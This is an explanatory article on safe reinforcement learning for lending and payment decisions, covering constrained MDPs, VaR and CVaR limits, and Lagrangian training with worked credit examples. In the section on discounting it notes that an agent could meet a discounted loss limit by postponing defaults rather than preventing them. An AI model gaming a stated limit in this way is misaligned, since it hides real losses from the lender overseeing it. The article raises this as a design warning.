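# Safe reinforcement learning for lending and payment decisions: setting risk limits, enforcing them, and where enforcement fails

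## What the agent decides and what a risk limit is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward after each one. In safe reinforcement learning, the program should earn as much reward as it can while keeping some other quantity, such as damage to a robot or money lost on bad loans, within a limit its owner has set. Banks and payment companies make many repeated decisions, including what credit limits and loan terms to set, which late payers to call, and which route a payment takes.

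A lender with 10,000 credit card accounts might decide each month whether to keep or raise each account's credit limit. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) used supervisory data on more than 70% of the US card market and found that about 12% of cards receive a limit increase each year, for a total of about $160 billion in new credit. Banks initiate about 80% of those increases without a request from the customer.

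### States, actions and rewards

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). The *state* is what the lender knows about an account when it decides: the balance, the limit, recent payments and an estimate of risk. The *action* is to keep or raise the limit. The *reward* is the month's profit on the account. The *transition* is the move to next month's state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so any history that matters, such as a run of missed payments, has to be part of the state.

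The learning system is the *agent*. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only this month's profit counts, so the agent will raise credit limits for people who borrow at once and default next year. At a monthly γ of 0.99, a euro two years away still counts for 79 cents.

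An agent that starts without knowing how customers respond must sometimes take actions that look inferior in order to learn. This is called *exploration*. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε at 5%, about 500 of the 10,000 customers would get a random decision every month.

### When a simpler method is enough

The agent should plan over many months because a higher limit changes the customer's later behaviour. Bord and colleagues tracked revolving debt, the balance that a customer carries over and pays interest on. After a bank-initiated increase, the share of the limit in use dipped, then returned to its old level within about six months, so debt had grown by about 30% of the added limit. Banks choose who gets an increase, so this comparison cannot by itself establish cause. *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments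 Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues, 2023) cites a randomised trial by Aydin at a large Turkish bank, which can establish cause and found that borrowing rose by 0.11 lira in the first quarter for each lira of added limit. More borrowing brings more interest income now and a larger loss if the customer later defaults, and a method that scores each month separately will miss part of that effect.

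Researchers have treated card limits as an MDP for more than twenty years. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) cites Trench and colleagues, who in 2003 computed credit-line increases and interest-rate cuts from a table of states. But a problem modeled as an MDP is not always sequential. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues worked with data from Rappi, a Latin American delivery and finance app, and their agent also chose between keeping a limit and raising it. Each step in their model is a customer rather than a month, and the agent goes through the portfolio once. The reward for each customer is the expected profit over the next quarter with a raise, less the expected profit without one. The state includes a running total of the provisions (money set aside for expected losses) that earlier decisions have added, but the reward does not depend on that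 total. The best policy for the model as written is therefore to raise every limit whose expected gain is positive, and an ordinary customer-by-customer calculation would find that policy from the same predictions.

*AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025), by two analysts at Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, compares two reinforcement learning agents with a conventional optimiser on a simulated portfolio of sub-prime and near-prime German card holders. The agents could keep each limit or raise it by up to 40% at a time. Over 24 months they earned €349,000 and €312,000, while the optimiser earned €458,000. (The conclusion gives the best agent's earnings as more than €380,000, which does not match the paper's table.) The optimiser had advantages that a live lender would lack, because it used the simulator's default curves and could choose any increase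 up to 40%, while the agents had ten fixed steps. However, it took up to several hours to set limits for a few hundred customers.

Bousoulas and Grassitelli conclude that mathematical programming remains the standard where the environment is stable and well understood, and that learning should help where default rates and spending keep shifting. The first claim follows from their results, but they did not test the second, and they list downturn scenarios as future work.

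A *bandit* falls between the two approaches. Like a reinforcement learning agent, it learns from outcomes, but only immediate ones, and it doesn't model how today's choice changes tomorrow's state. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) frames loan approval this way, which is reasonable when the decision on one applicant doesn't affect the next. Some lenders need only a predictive model that does no exploration. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a project to build one at Venezolano de Crédito, a bank whose committees had set limits by hand. The model is a classifier that predicts whether a card holder should get an adjustment.

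### Measuring the risk

Lenders describe the risk on an account with three quantities. The *probability of default* is the estimated chance that the borrower stops repaying within a stated period. *Loss given default* is the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover. *Exposure* is the amount at stake when default happens, including credit that the customer has not yet drawn but probably will. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss.

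The undrawn part matters a good deal for limit increases. Borrowers close to default tend to use up their remaining credit, so banking rules count a fraction of it, the credit conversion factor, as exposure. Suppose a customer owes €1,000 on a €2,000 limit and the factor is one half, so the exposure is €1,500. With a 4% probability of default and a 60% loss given default, the expected loss is €36. Raising the limit to €2,400 increases the expected loss to €40.80 before the customer has spent anything more. If the lender raises the limit on 10,000 such accounts, it must provide for another €48,000 the same day.

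Expected loss is an average, but lenders also have to survive bad years. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that is not exceeded with a stated probability, such as 95%. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, such as the worst 5%. The two measures can differ widely. If a policy earns €1 million in nineteen years out of twenty and loses €5 million in the other, its 95% VaR shows no loss, while its CVaR over the worst 5% is €5 million.

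### Why profit, or profit with a penalty, is not a limit

The same policy earns €700,000 a year on average. An agent that maximises expected profit will choose it over one that earns a steady €650,000, even if the bad year would close the lender. Putting credit losses into the reward, as both card-limit studies do, does not prevent this, because the agent will still accept any amount of expected loss if the extra income covers it.

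Profit can also conflict with the customer's interests. Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2025), in *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare*, note that card lenders make most of their profit from people who carry debt. They found that bank-initiated increases were 1.5 to 2 times as common among those customers as among people who pay in full. In their economic model, banning increases for indebted borrowers raises average welfare by the equivalent of 1.1% of consumption. That figure depends on the assumption that some borrowers struggle with self-control, but the targeting was observed in the data, and an agent rewarded only for profit has a strong incentive to learn it.

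One way to discourage losses is to subtract c times the expected loss from income, with c above 1. This fixed penalty sets an exchange rate between income and losses, not a ceiling on losses. Suppose the lender has three policies to choose from and will accept an expected credit loss of at most €40,000. The figures are invented and are in thousands of euros.

| Policy | Income before credit losses | Expected credit loss | Profit |
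|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 132 | 40 | 92 |
| C | 200 | 100 | 100 |

B is the most profitable policy within the limit, but no value of c selects it. When c is below about 1.11, C has the highest penalised score, and C breaks the limit. When c is above 1.11, A has the highest score, and A leaves most of the allowance unused. The lender could choose randomly between A and C, with a one-in-three chance of C, which would make the expected loss exactly 40. But the penalty would not set those odds, and whenever C was chosen the lender would be running a policy that loses 100.

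Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same failure for a small mathematical problem and raise two practical objections. First, a usable coefficient can be slow to find. They needed seven full training runs to find an acceptable penalty for a neural network that had to set at least half of its parameters to zero. Second, penalties weaken accountability, which may be the more serious problem for a lender. Anyone can loosen the requirement by lowering c, and the change will pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences and object to them only for non-negotiable requirements. They also grant that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. A stated limit still gives an auditor a number to check.

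### The constrained problem

A *constrained MDP* keeps the limit separate from the reward. Each step produces a reward r and also a cost c (from here on the cost itself, not the penalty rate), which for the card lender might be the month's credit loss. The lender then wants

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

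The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative cost is at most d. A policy that meets this cost limit is *feasible*. A lender with several limits defines a separate cost for each, with its own d.

The formula discounts costs as well as rewards. When the cost is money, a loss in two years' time therefore uses up less of the allowance than the same loss today, and d will not match a budget in the accounts. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps, which is closer to an annual loss budget. The limit also applies to the average cost, so a feasible policy can still overshoot in a particular year. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this expected-cost form one of the most popular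 and describe six others, some of which must hold in every run or at every step.

### Four kinds of limit

Credit-loss and capital limits fit the formula best because the cost is uncertain, it builds up across the portfolio, and the lender learns its size only months after the decision.

An expected-cost constraint is the wrong tool for a legal ban, since one unlawful credit limit increase is a breach even if the other 9,999 accounts comply. In the United Kingdom, a lender may not raise the limit of a customer who has been in persistent debt for twelve months or more, which means paying more in interest and fees than in principal. Australia bans bank-initiated increases, and Canada requires the customer's consent each time. Bord and colleagues, who survey these rules, report that EU member states have until November 20, 2026 to require a customer's request or approval. The United States mainly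 requires that the borrower be able to pay. A lender can usually check from its own records whether an increase is prohibited before it acts, so a shield, a component that blocks forbidden actions, can enforce the ban.

Fairness requirements concern comparisons between groups. For example, among equally creditworthy customers, a lender might cap the difference between two groups in the share who receive increases. No single decision can satisfy or breach that cap, and the lender must first choose the groups and the measure. Some fairness requirements are also law, but checking them still requires comparing groups.

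Capacity and budget limits are the simplest risk limits. If staff can review 200 proposed increases a month, the 201st has to wait. The lender knows the exact count immediately, but decisions about different accounts affect each other, because approving one customer uses up a place that another might have had. Staying within the review quota also doesn't show what the agent's credit losses would be in a recession.

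### Breaches during learning and after release

The usual definition of safety applies to the finished policy. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), for example, counts a policy as safe if its expected cumulative cost is below the threshold. The agent starts out without knowing the costs or the transitions, so it may breach the limit many times before it learns a policy that respects it. Some researchers therefore measure safety during training separately from the safety of the final policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a cost rate, which is the total cost the agent incurs during training divided by the number of steps it takes.

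For a lender, the difference depends on where the learning happens. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues ruled out learning on live accounts because seemingly random limit decisions would treat customers badly and the result of each would take three months to appear. They built a simulator from past records instead. Breaches inside a simulator do no real harm, but any error in the simulated customers passes into the policy. The Advanzia simulation gives an idea of what live exploration might have cost. The agent that performed worse over the full period lost an average of €2,700 a month for the first eleven months, which Bousoulas and Grassitelli attribute largely to bold limits for risky accounts.

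Many card companies still run large-scale live experiments to tune their rules for credit limit increases, according to Bord and colleagues, who liken the practice to reinforcement learning. After release, a policy that kept within its risk limit on last year's customers may also exceed it when the economy or the customers change. An agent that keeps learning in live use can exceed its limit through experimentation and changed conditions at once, and its owner cannot tell from a single monthly loss figure which of the two has happened.

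## Turning a risk limit into a constraint

Suppose a lender wants to keep its credit losses within 3% of the amount lent. It has to decide whether that limit applies to the average over many years, to nineteen years out of twenty, or to every year. These are different constraints, and a policy that satisfies one can badly violate another.

Two invented policies, unrelated to those in the earlier table, show how much the readings differ. Policy A loses 3 per 100 lent every year. Policy B loses 1 per 100 lent in 95% of years and 41 per 100 in the other 5%. B's average loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 41 = 3, the same as A's.

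### Limits on an average

The constrained MDP introduced above keeps the expected discounted sum of costs at or below d. A lender might use this form for its yearly provisions budget, because that budget is itself a forecast of average losses. Lu and Yi (2026) note in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that such a limit does not directly control the probability of rare, expensive runs. An expected-loss limit of 3 therefore allows both A and B.

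A payment company runs continuously and has no natural end date, so it may prefer to limit the long-run average cost per period:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

With days as periods, this could cap average fraud losses at €5,000 a day. It allows a long run of high losses, because the effect of any finite number of days on the average shrinks to zero as T grows. A constant monthly cost c has a discounted sum of c/(1 − γ), so at a monthly γ of 0.99, a discounted budget of 40 corresponds to an average limit of 0.4 a month.

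A lender can also limit the expected cost separately at every step, with a threshold ξ that may change over time:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s_h,a_h)]\le \xi_h \quad \text{for every step } h$$

A separate limit for each month would suit a cap on expected new provisions that tightens when capital is short. Low provisions in December then cannot offset high provisions in January. However, each limit applies to the average across that month's possible outcomes, so actual provisions can still end up far above it.

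### Limits on a probability, and on what lies beyond it

A *chance constraint* limits how often the total may exceed d:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

For the lender, d could be a yearly loss of 3 per 100 and δ could be 5%. A related version, the *joint chance constraint*, limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. A payment company could use it to require a less than 1% chance that its settlement account runs short at any time during the day. Both versions permit a breach of any size if breaches are rare enough.

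A VaR limit is equivalent to this chance constraint, because the 95% VaR of a loss L is at most d exactly when L is at most d with at least 95% probability. The 95% VaR is 3 for policy A and 1 for policy B, so a VaR limit of 3 admits both, and a lender ranking them by VaR would prefer B. B's VaR would still be 1 if it lost 100 in its bad years instead of 41.

CVaR does depend on the size of the bad losses. At the 95% level the limit is

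$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}(L)=\frac{1}{0.05}\int_{0.95}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_{u}(L)\,du\;\le\; d$$

which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A's CVaR is 3 and B's is 41, so a CVaR limit of 10 rejects B. CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level. A CVaR limit therefore guarantees the matching chance constraint as well, a fact that *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses to control a walking robot.

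A common shortcut, used in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. This is correct when losses vary continuously, but it can be wrong when they take only a few values, such as default or no default. B loses at least its VaR of 1 in every year, so the shortcut averages all the years and wrongly gives B a CVaR of 3.

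A CVaR limit has a gap of its own, which a third policy exposes:

| Policy | Yearly loss per 100 lent | Average | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 always | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 in 95% of years, 41 in 5% | 3 | 1 | 41 |
| C | 2 in 99% of years, 42 in 1% | 2.4 | 2 | 10 |

C passes all three limits and still loses 42 in one year out of a hundred. A lender that could not survive such a year should calculate CVaR over a smaller tail, such as the worst 1% of years, where C's CVaR is 42.

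A lender could also cap the variance of the return, which Wachi and colleagues link to the Sharpe ratio that investors use. B's losses have a variance of 76 and A's have none, so a variance cap could also reject B. But unexpectedly small losses raise the variance too, and few lenders would want to forbid those.

### Limits without exceptions

The strictest forms must hold with probability one, either for the total or at every step:

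$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\Big)=1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(c(s_h,a_h)\le \xi_h\big)=1 \;\text{ for every } h$$

A constraint on each step suits a legal ban. The lender sets the cost to 1 for a prohibited credit limit increase and the threshold to 0. A constraint on the total cost suits a monthly quota of 200 manual reviews. Neither constraint prevents harm that the cost does not count, such as a lawful increase that is likely to leave the customer in financial trouble.

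A limit on credit losses that allows no exceptions becomes a cap on exposure, because all borrowers could in principle default together. If the lender recovers 40% of defaulted debt and can never lose more than €600,000, it can have at most €1 million of exposure. This cap is reasonable, and the lender can check it before each decision, but it doesn't depend on how risky the borrowers are.

### Converting one form into another

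Most ready-made software handles a limit on the expected cumulative cost or a limit on the total cost that must hold with probability one, according to a survey by Wachi and colleagues. A lender with a different limit may therefore want to convert it to one of these. Wachi and colleagues prove which conversions are exact and which only err on the safe side, but they do not cover limits on the long-run average or CVaR.

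Some exact conversions are simple. A limit on time spent in unsafe states becomes an expected-cost limit if each visit costs 1. A limit on the total becomes a limit at every step if the agent keeps track of the budget it has left, η. The budget starts at ξ and changes by

$$\eta_{h+1}=\frac{\eta_h-c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma_c}$$

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, a lender that has used 5 of a yearly budget of 12 by June has 7 left, and July's cost may be anything up to 7. The yearly total stays within 12 exactly when every month's cost stays within what remains. The price is a larger state, because the policy must now depend on the remaining budget as well as on the customers.

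The survey converts expected totals into expected per-step limits in the same way. However, the monthly thresholds are the policy's own expected remaining budgets, so they change with the policy and the lender cannot publish them in advance. Twelve fixed limits of 1 a month are stricter than a single limit of 12 a year, because they reject a policy with an expected loss of 2 in January and nothing in February.

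A joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of at least one shortage, can only be replaced by a stricter limit on the expected number of shortages. The probability is never more than the expected number, so limiting the number also limits the probability. Suppose a payment policy leaves the settlement account short on one day in a hundred, for ten hours of that day. The probability of a shortage on any given day is 1%, but the expected number of short hours per day is 0.1. A limit of 0.01 on the expected number would reject this policy, even though it meets the company's 1% limit.

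Using an expected-cost limit in place of a chance constraint on the total can be even more restrictive. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a probabilistic one, although the two are not equivalent. By Markov's inequality, an expected loss of at most 0.5 guarantees that losses exceed 10 in no more than 5% of years. But that limit rejects policy A, even though it never loses more than 3.

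Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, bring several forms into one framework. They add the cost so far to the state and subtract a penalty, λ times the total cost, from any run that ends over the limit. An infinite λ rules out every such run. A finite one is enough to satisfy a chance constraint if

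$$\lambda\ge\frac{\Psi^{*}-\bar{\Psi}}{\alpha\, c_{\max}}$$

where Ψ* is the best return with no limit, Ψ̄ is the best return with no overruns at all, α is the allowed probability of an overrun and c_max is the cost limit. With returns of 100 and 80, α at 5% and a limit of 10, λ must be at least 40. This guarantees a policy within the limit, which may be much more cautious than necessary.

They also prove that with a different penalty, which does not grow with the size of the cost, the resulting policy is the best one under a chance constraint at some level α. But λ determines α, so the lender still has to adjust a penalty until the limit is right. Their "CVaR" constraint limits the expected excess over c_max instead of the standard CVaR. For policy B with c_max = 10, the expected excess is 0.05 × 31 = 1.55, while the standard CVaR is 41.

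### How CVaR enters training

CVaR is awkward to train on because the cases that make up the worst 5% change whenever the policy changes. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, get round this with an auxiliary variable t, a trial threshold that separates ordinary losses from bad ones. For a loss Z and a tail share β,

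$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\beta}(Z)=\min_{t}\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-t)_{+}\big]\Big\}$$

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. (Here β is the 5%, not the 95%.) For policy B, t = 0 gives 20 × 3 = 60. Raising t to 1 gives 1 + 20 × 0.05 × 40 = 41. Every t from 1 to 41 gives the same answer, and higher values give more, so the minimum is 41. In general the VaR is one of the values of t at which the formula reaches its minimum.

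Replacing (1/β)(·)₊ with another suitable function g, which sets how heavily losses above t count, gives a different risk measure. This family, called the *optimized certainty equivalents*, also includes measures that combine the mean with the variance.

When t is fixed, each cost c can be replaced with t + (c − t)₊/β, and the CVaR limit becomes an ordinary limit on the expected new cost. A standard algorithm can train the policy under that limit. An outer loop then adjusts t and the Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. An imperfect t does little harm because the formula never gives less than the true CVaR. A policy that passes with the wrong t would also pass with the right one, although the agent may have given up some profit.

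Lee and colleagues prove that their training problem matches the original if, for a range of thresholds around the best t, some policy meets the limits with some margin. In practice they do not know that range and have to search. Each update of t and λ requires a new, nearly optimal policy, and their training runs took 5 million to 18 million steps.

The evidence comes from robotics benchmarks. On four simple navigation tasks, the average cost over the last ten episodes was zero, compared with between 38 and 207 for an agent with no constraint. Reward fell on some tasks, including from 24.29 to 2.58 on one where the robot had to press buttons, but it rose from 0.93 to 2.42 on one where the robot had to push an object. Ten episodes are not strong evidence about tail risk, just as ten good years would not be strong evidence that a lender's capital limit is adequate.

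### Bad months and bad years

Lee and colleagues' method applies CVaR to single steps. If each step is a month, the constraint limits the average loss in the worst 5% of months, with discounting giving earlier months more weight. A lender usually cares about the whole portfolio's losses in the worst years, which can be very different from losses in the worst months.

Suppose two loan portfolios each lose nothing in 95% of months and 2 per 100 lent in the other 5%. Each has a monthly CVaR of 2 and an average yearly loss of 1.2. In the first portfolio, the bad months occur independently, and the yearly CVaR is about 4.9. In the second, they all fall in the same year, during a recession that occurs once in twenty years, and the yearly CVaR is 24. A constraint on single months treats the two portfolios the same, although the second loses about five times as much in a bad year.

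Capital limits therefore call for CVaR on the total, as in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big)\le d$$

A limit on CVaR is harder to train for. Most algorithms use the Bellman equation, which scores an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of the next state. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain that the CVaR of a total depends on whole runs and can't be calculated recursively from the original states. The usual remedy is to add a continuous variable to the state, much like the remaining budget above.

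Other researchers keep the recursion and apply CVaR at each step to everything that comes after it. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) compares the two approaches. CVaR on the total can let an agent enter high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control. It can also make plans inconsistent over time, so a lender that replans in June may depart from the policy it chose in January. The step-by-step recursion avoids this inconsistency but can be too cautious. With a 5% tail, two steps can put heavy weight on outcomes as rare as 1 in 400.

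*Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an investment study, uses another version, subtracting a CVaR penalty at each step and adding up the results. The paper states that this differs from both the recursive form and the CVaR of the final loss. A lender needs to know which version a "CVaR-constrained" agent used before comparing the agent's figures with its own capital limit.

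### Why tail limits need more data

Twenty years of records contain, on average, one year from the worst 5%. The lender can use the other nineteen to estimate how common bad years are, but can learn very little from them about how bad those years get. A larger portfolio does not help, because 10,000 accounts that went through the same recession are still evidence about only one recession.

Learning takes more data as the tail share τ shrinks. For CVaR on the total, *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) cites a lower bound on the data needed that is proportional to 1/(τε²), where ε is the acceptable error. At a 5% tail, the factor 1/τ is 20.

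In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) give a method for the recursive version whose sample requirement grows as 1/τ², where τ is the tail fraction. They proved only that growth of about 1/τ is unavoidable, but Mortensen and Talebi have since shown that 1/τ² is the correct rate. The 1/τ² factor is 400 for a 5% tail and 10,000 for a 1% tail. These are worst-case results, so a particular lending problem may need fewer samples.

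*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that in the recursive case, a very cautious agent needs many runs to explore states that matter a great deal but are hard to reach. A lender cannot create a recession to collect more data. It can simulate one, but then the size of the tail depends on the simulator's assumptions.

Chance constraints also need more data near the limit. Lu and Yi build a table of the probability of a breach from each combination of state, remaining budget and time. Where the transition probabilities are uncertain, they use the worst ones consistent with the data, and they round budgets down and costs up. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for safety grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin below the allowed probability. If the lender allows a breach in 5% of years and wants to find a policy that breaches in 4%, ρ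 is one percentage point. Finding a policy that breaches in 4.5% of years would halve ρ and require about four times as much data.

Lu and Yi also show that a chance constraint can make computation hard without requiring unusually many samples. But their result assumes a solver for the hard planning problem and a simulator that can produce the next state for any state and action. A lender cannot draw many independent samples of next month for the same customer. The section on testing covers the separate question of how many observations a lender needs to verify that a finished policy meets its limit.

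### A VaR limit that comes before profit

A strict tail limit can also prevent a lender from collecting the data it lacks. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a mainstream bank and a more expensive subprime bank. In each period, both banks decide whether to lend to a majority group and a minority group, and applicants take the cheaper offer. Each bank maximises expected profit subject to a limit on the probability α that profit falls below a floor ρ. The limit is "lexically prior" to profit, so a bank that cannot meet it does not lend, however profitable the loan looks.

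Both groups have the same average return μ, and the banks know it. They have to estimate how much the minority group's returns vary. If a bank considers one group on its own and returns follow a normal distribution, it lends only when its estimate of the standard deviation satisfies

$$\hat{\sigma}\le\frac{\rho-\mu}{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}$$

where Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645 for α = 5%. Take an average return of 2 and a floor of −8, again invented figures. The bank lends if it believes the standard deviation is at most 6.1. Suppose the true value is 5 but the bank starts out believing it is 8. It refuses the whole group. Only the bank that makes a loan sees whether the borrower repays, so the mainstream bank never learns that its estimate is wrong, and it refuses the group again in the next period.

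The subprime bank's higher rates let it tolerate more variation, so it lends to the minority group. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that this can continue indefinitely, even if neither bank intends to discriminate. The minority borrowers stay in expensive loans although they are, on average, as creditworthy as everyone else.

They also prove that a temporary subsidy can end the trap. In the example, a payment of about 3.2 in the first period would bring the bank within its VaR limit. As repayments come in, its estimate falls towards 5, and once the estimate is below 6.1 the bank no longer needs the subsidy. In the model, competition then drives the subprime bank's extra charge to zero.

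Bouyamourn and Tolbert do not test any of this on loan data. They assume the mistaken belief about the minority group, though they cite evidence that credit files for minority applicants are more often incomplete or noisy. The model also adds the two groups' standard deviations, which overstates the bank's risk unless the groups' returns rise and fall together. The printed formula for the subprime bank's profit multiplies its losses as well as its gains, which contradicts the text and would make that bank less tolerant of variation.

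The mechanism does not depend on those details, and Bouyamourn and Tolbert expect it to carry over to CVaR. A reinforcement learning agent could fall into the same trap whenever its risk estimate rules out the loans that would correct the estimate. The lender could reserve a small loss allowance for such loans, which would work much like the subsidy. It should also check approval rates by group, because a bank in this trap still meets its risk limit, so checking the limit alone would not reveal the problem.

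### What to write down

Two teams can both report a "5% CVaR limit of 10" and mean quite different things. To make the limit checkable, a lender has to record six choices:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Cost | Credit losses after recoveries |
| Unit | The whole card portfolio |
| Horizon | One calendar year, plus expected later losses on accounts still open |
| Discounting | None for costs |
| Tail level | Worst 5% of years |
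| Limit | 10 per 100 lent |

The effect of a tail-risk limit depends heavily on whether it applies to each account or to the whole portfolio. Take a loan with a 4% probability of default and a 60% loss given default. For that account alone, the 95% VaR is zero, because the probability of default is below 5%, while the 95% CVaR is 48 per 100 lent. For a portfolio of 10,000 such loans that default independently, the CVaR is only about 2.6 per 100 lent. If they can only default together, it is 48. An account-level CVaR limit would therefore reject nearly all ordinary lending, and a portfolio-level limit is only as reliable as its assumption about how defaults cluster.

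Discounting can make late defaults count for too little. Suppose the limit on discounted expected losses is €40,000 and the discount factor γ is 0.99 a month. A policy that expects to lose €45,000 in month 6 exceeds the limit, because the loss counts as about €42,400. A policy that expects to lose €60,000 in month 48 meets it, because the loss counts as about €37,000. With a γ of 0.95, the €60,000 would count as only about €5,100. An agent that can lengthen loan terms or grant payment holidays could therefore meet its limit by postponing defaults without preventing any.

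The lender can avoid this by discounting profits but not costs, since the constraint forms in Wachi and colleagues' survey allow separate discount factors. The drawback is that an algorithm then has to estimate reward and cost separately, whereas with equal factors it can combine them into a single sum and train on that.

Even without discounting, a one-year horizon leaves out a default in month 13. The horizon in the table therefore includes expected later losses on accounts that are still open.

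## Training with Lagrange multipliers and the main alternatives

Once a lender has written its limit as a constraint, it needs an algorithm to find a policy that satisfies the constraint. The most common approach subtracts a penalty λ, the Lagrange multiplier, from the agent's reward for each unit of cost. Unlike the fixed penalty discussed earlier, λ changes during training, rising when the cost is above the limit and falling when the cost is below it.

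### From a limit to a price

Write J_R(π) for a policy's expected return and J_C(π) for its expected cumulative cost. The *Lagrangian* combines them with the limit d:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy complies, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, which leaves L equal to the return. The policy with the highest L against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

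Training reverses the order. It finds the best policy for each λ, then looks for the λ that makes this best score lowest:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;L(\pi,\lambda)$$

This is the *dual problem*. Its advantage is that λd is a constant while λ stays fixed, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm can work on it. The outer problem needs only the slope of L with respect to λ, which is d − J_C(π). Stepping against that slope with step size η gives

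$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

Researchers call this update *gradient ascent*, because λ climbs while the cost exceeds the limit, even though the outer problem is a minimisation.

### The training loop

1. **Collect data.** Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. **Estimate return and cost.** Average the recorded costs to estimate J_C, and train one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost.
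3. **Update the policy.** Make actions more likely if their predicted reward minus λ times their predicted cost is high.
4. **Update λ.** Raise it if the estimated cost is above d and lower it if the cost is below d.
5. **Repeat** with data from the new policy.

Suppose the limit is 40, the step size is 0.01 and λ starts at 1.20. If the first batch has a measured cost of 46, λ rises to 1.26. If the next has a cost of 37, λ falls to 1.23. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used 1,750 such rounds per run, with 20,000 steps in each round.

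Nothing in this loop prevents the policy from breaching the limit before λ settles. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Lagrangian policy as safe only asymptotically, meaning as training time approaches infinity. The lender should therefore run the loop in a simulator.

### What the duality result promises

Reversing the order of the two choices gives the dual value, which can be higher than the best return within the limit but never lower. The difference between them is the *duality gap*.

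The three invented policies from the first section, A, B and C, have such a gap. Their incomes are 100, 132 and 200, and their losses are 10, 40 and 100. With a loss limit of 40, the best compliant policy is B, which earns 132. But the dual value is 133.3, at λ = 1.11, where A and C tie and B scores slightly less than either. The random mixture of A and C described in the first section also earns 133.3, so the gap disappears if the lender may use it.

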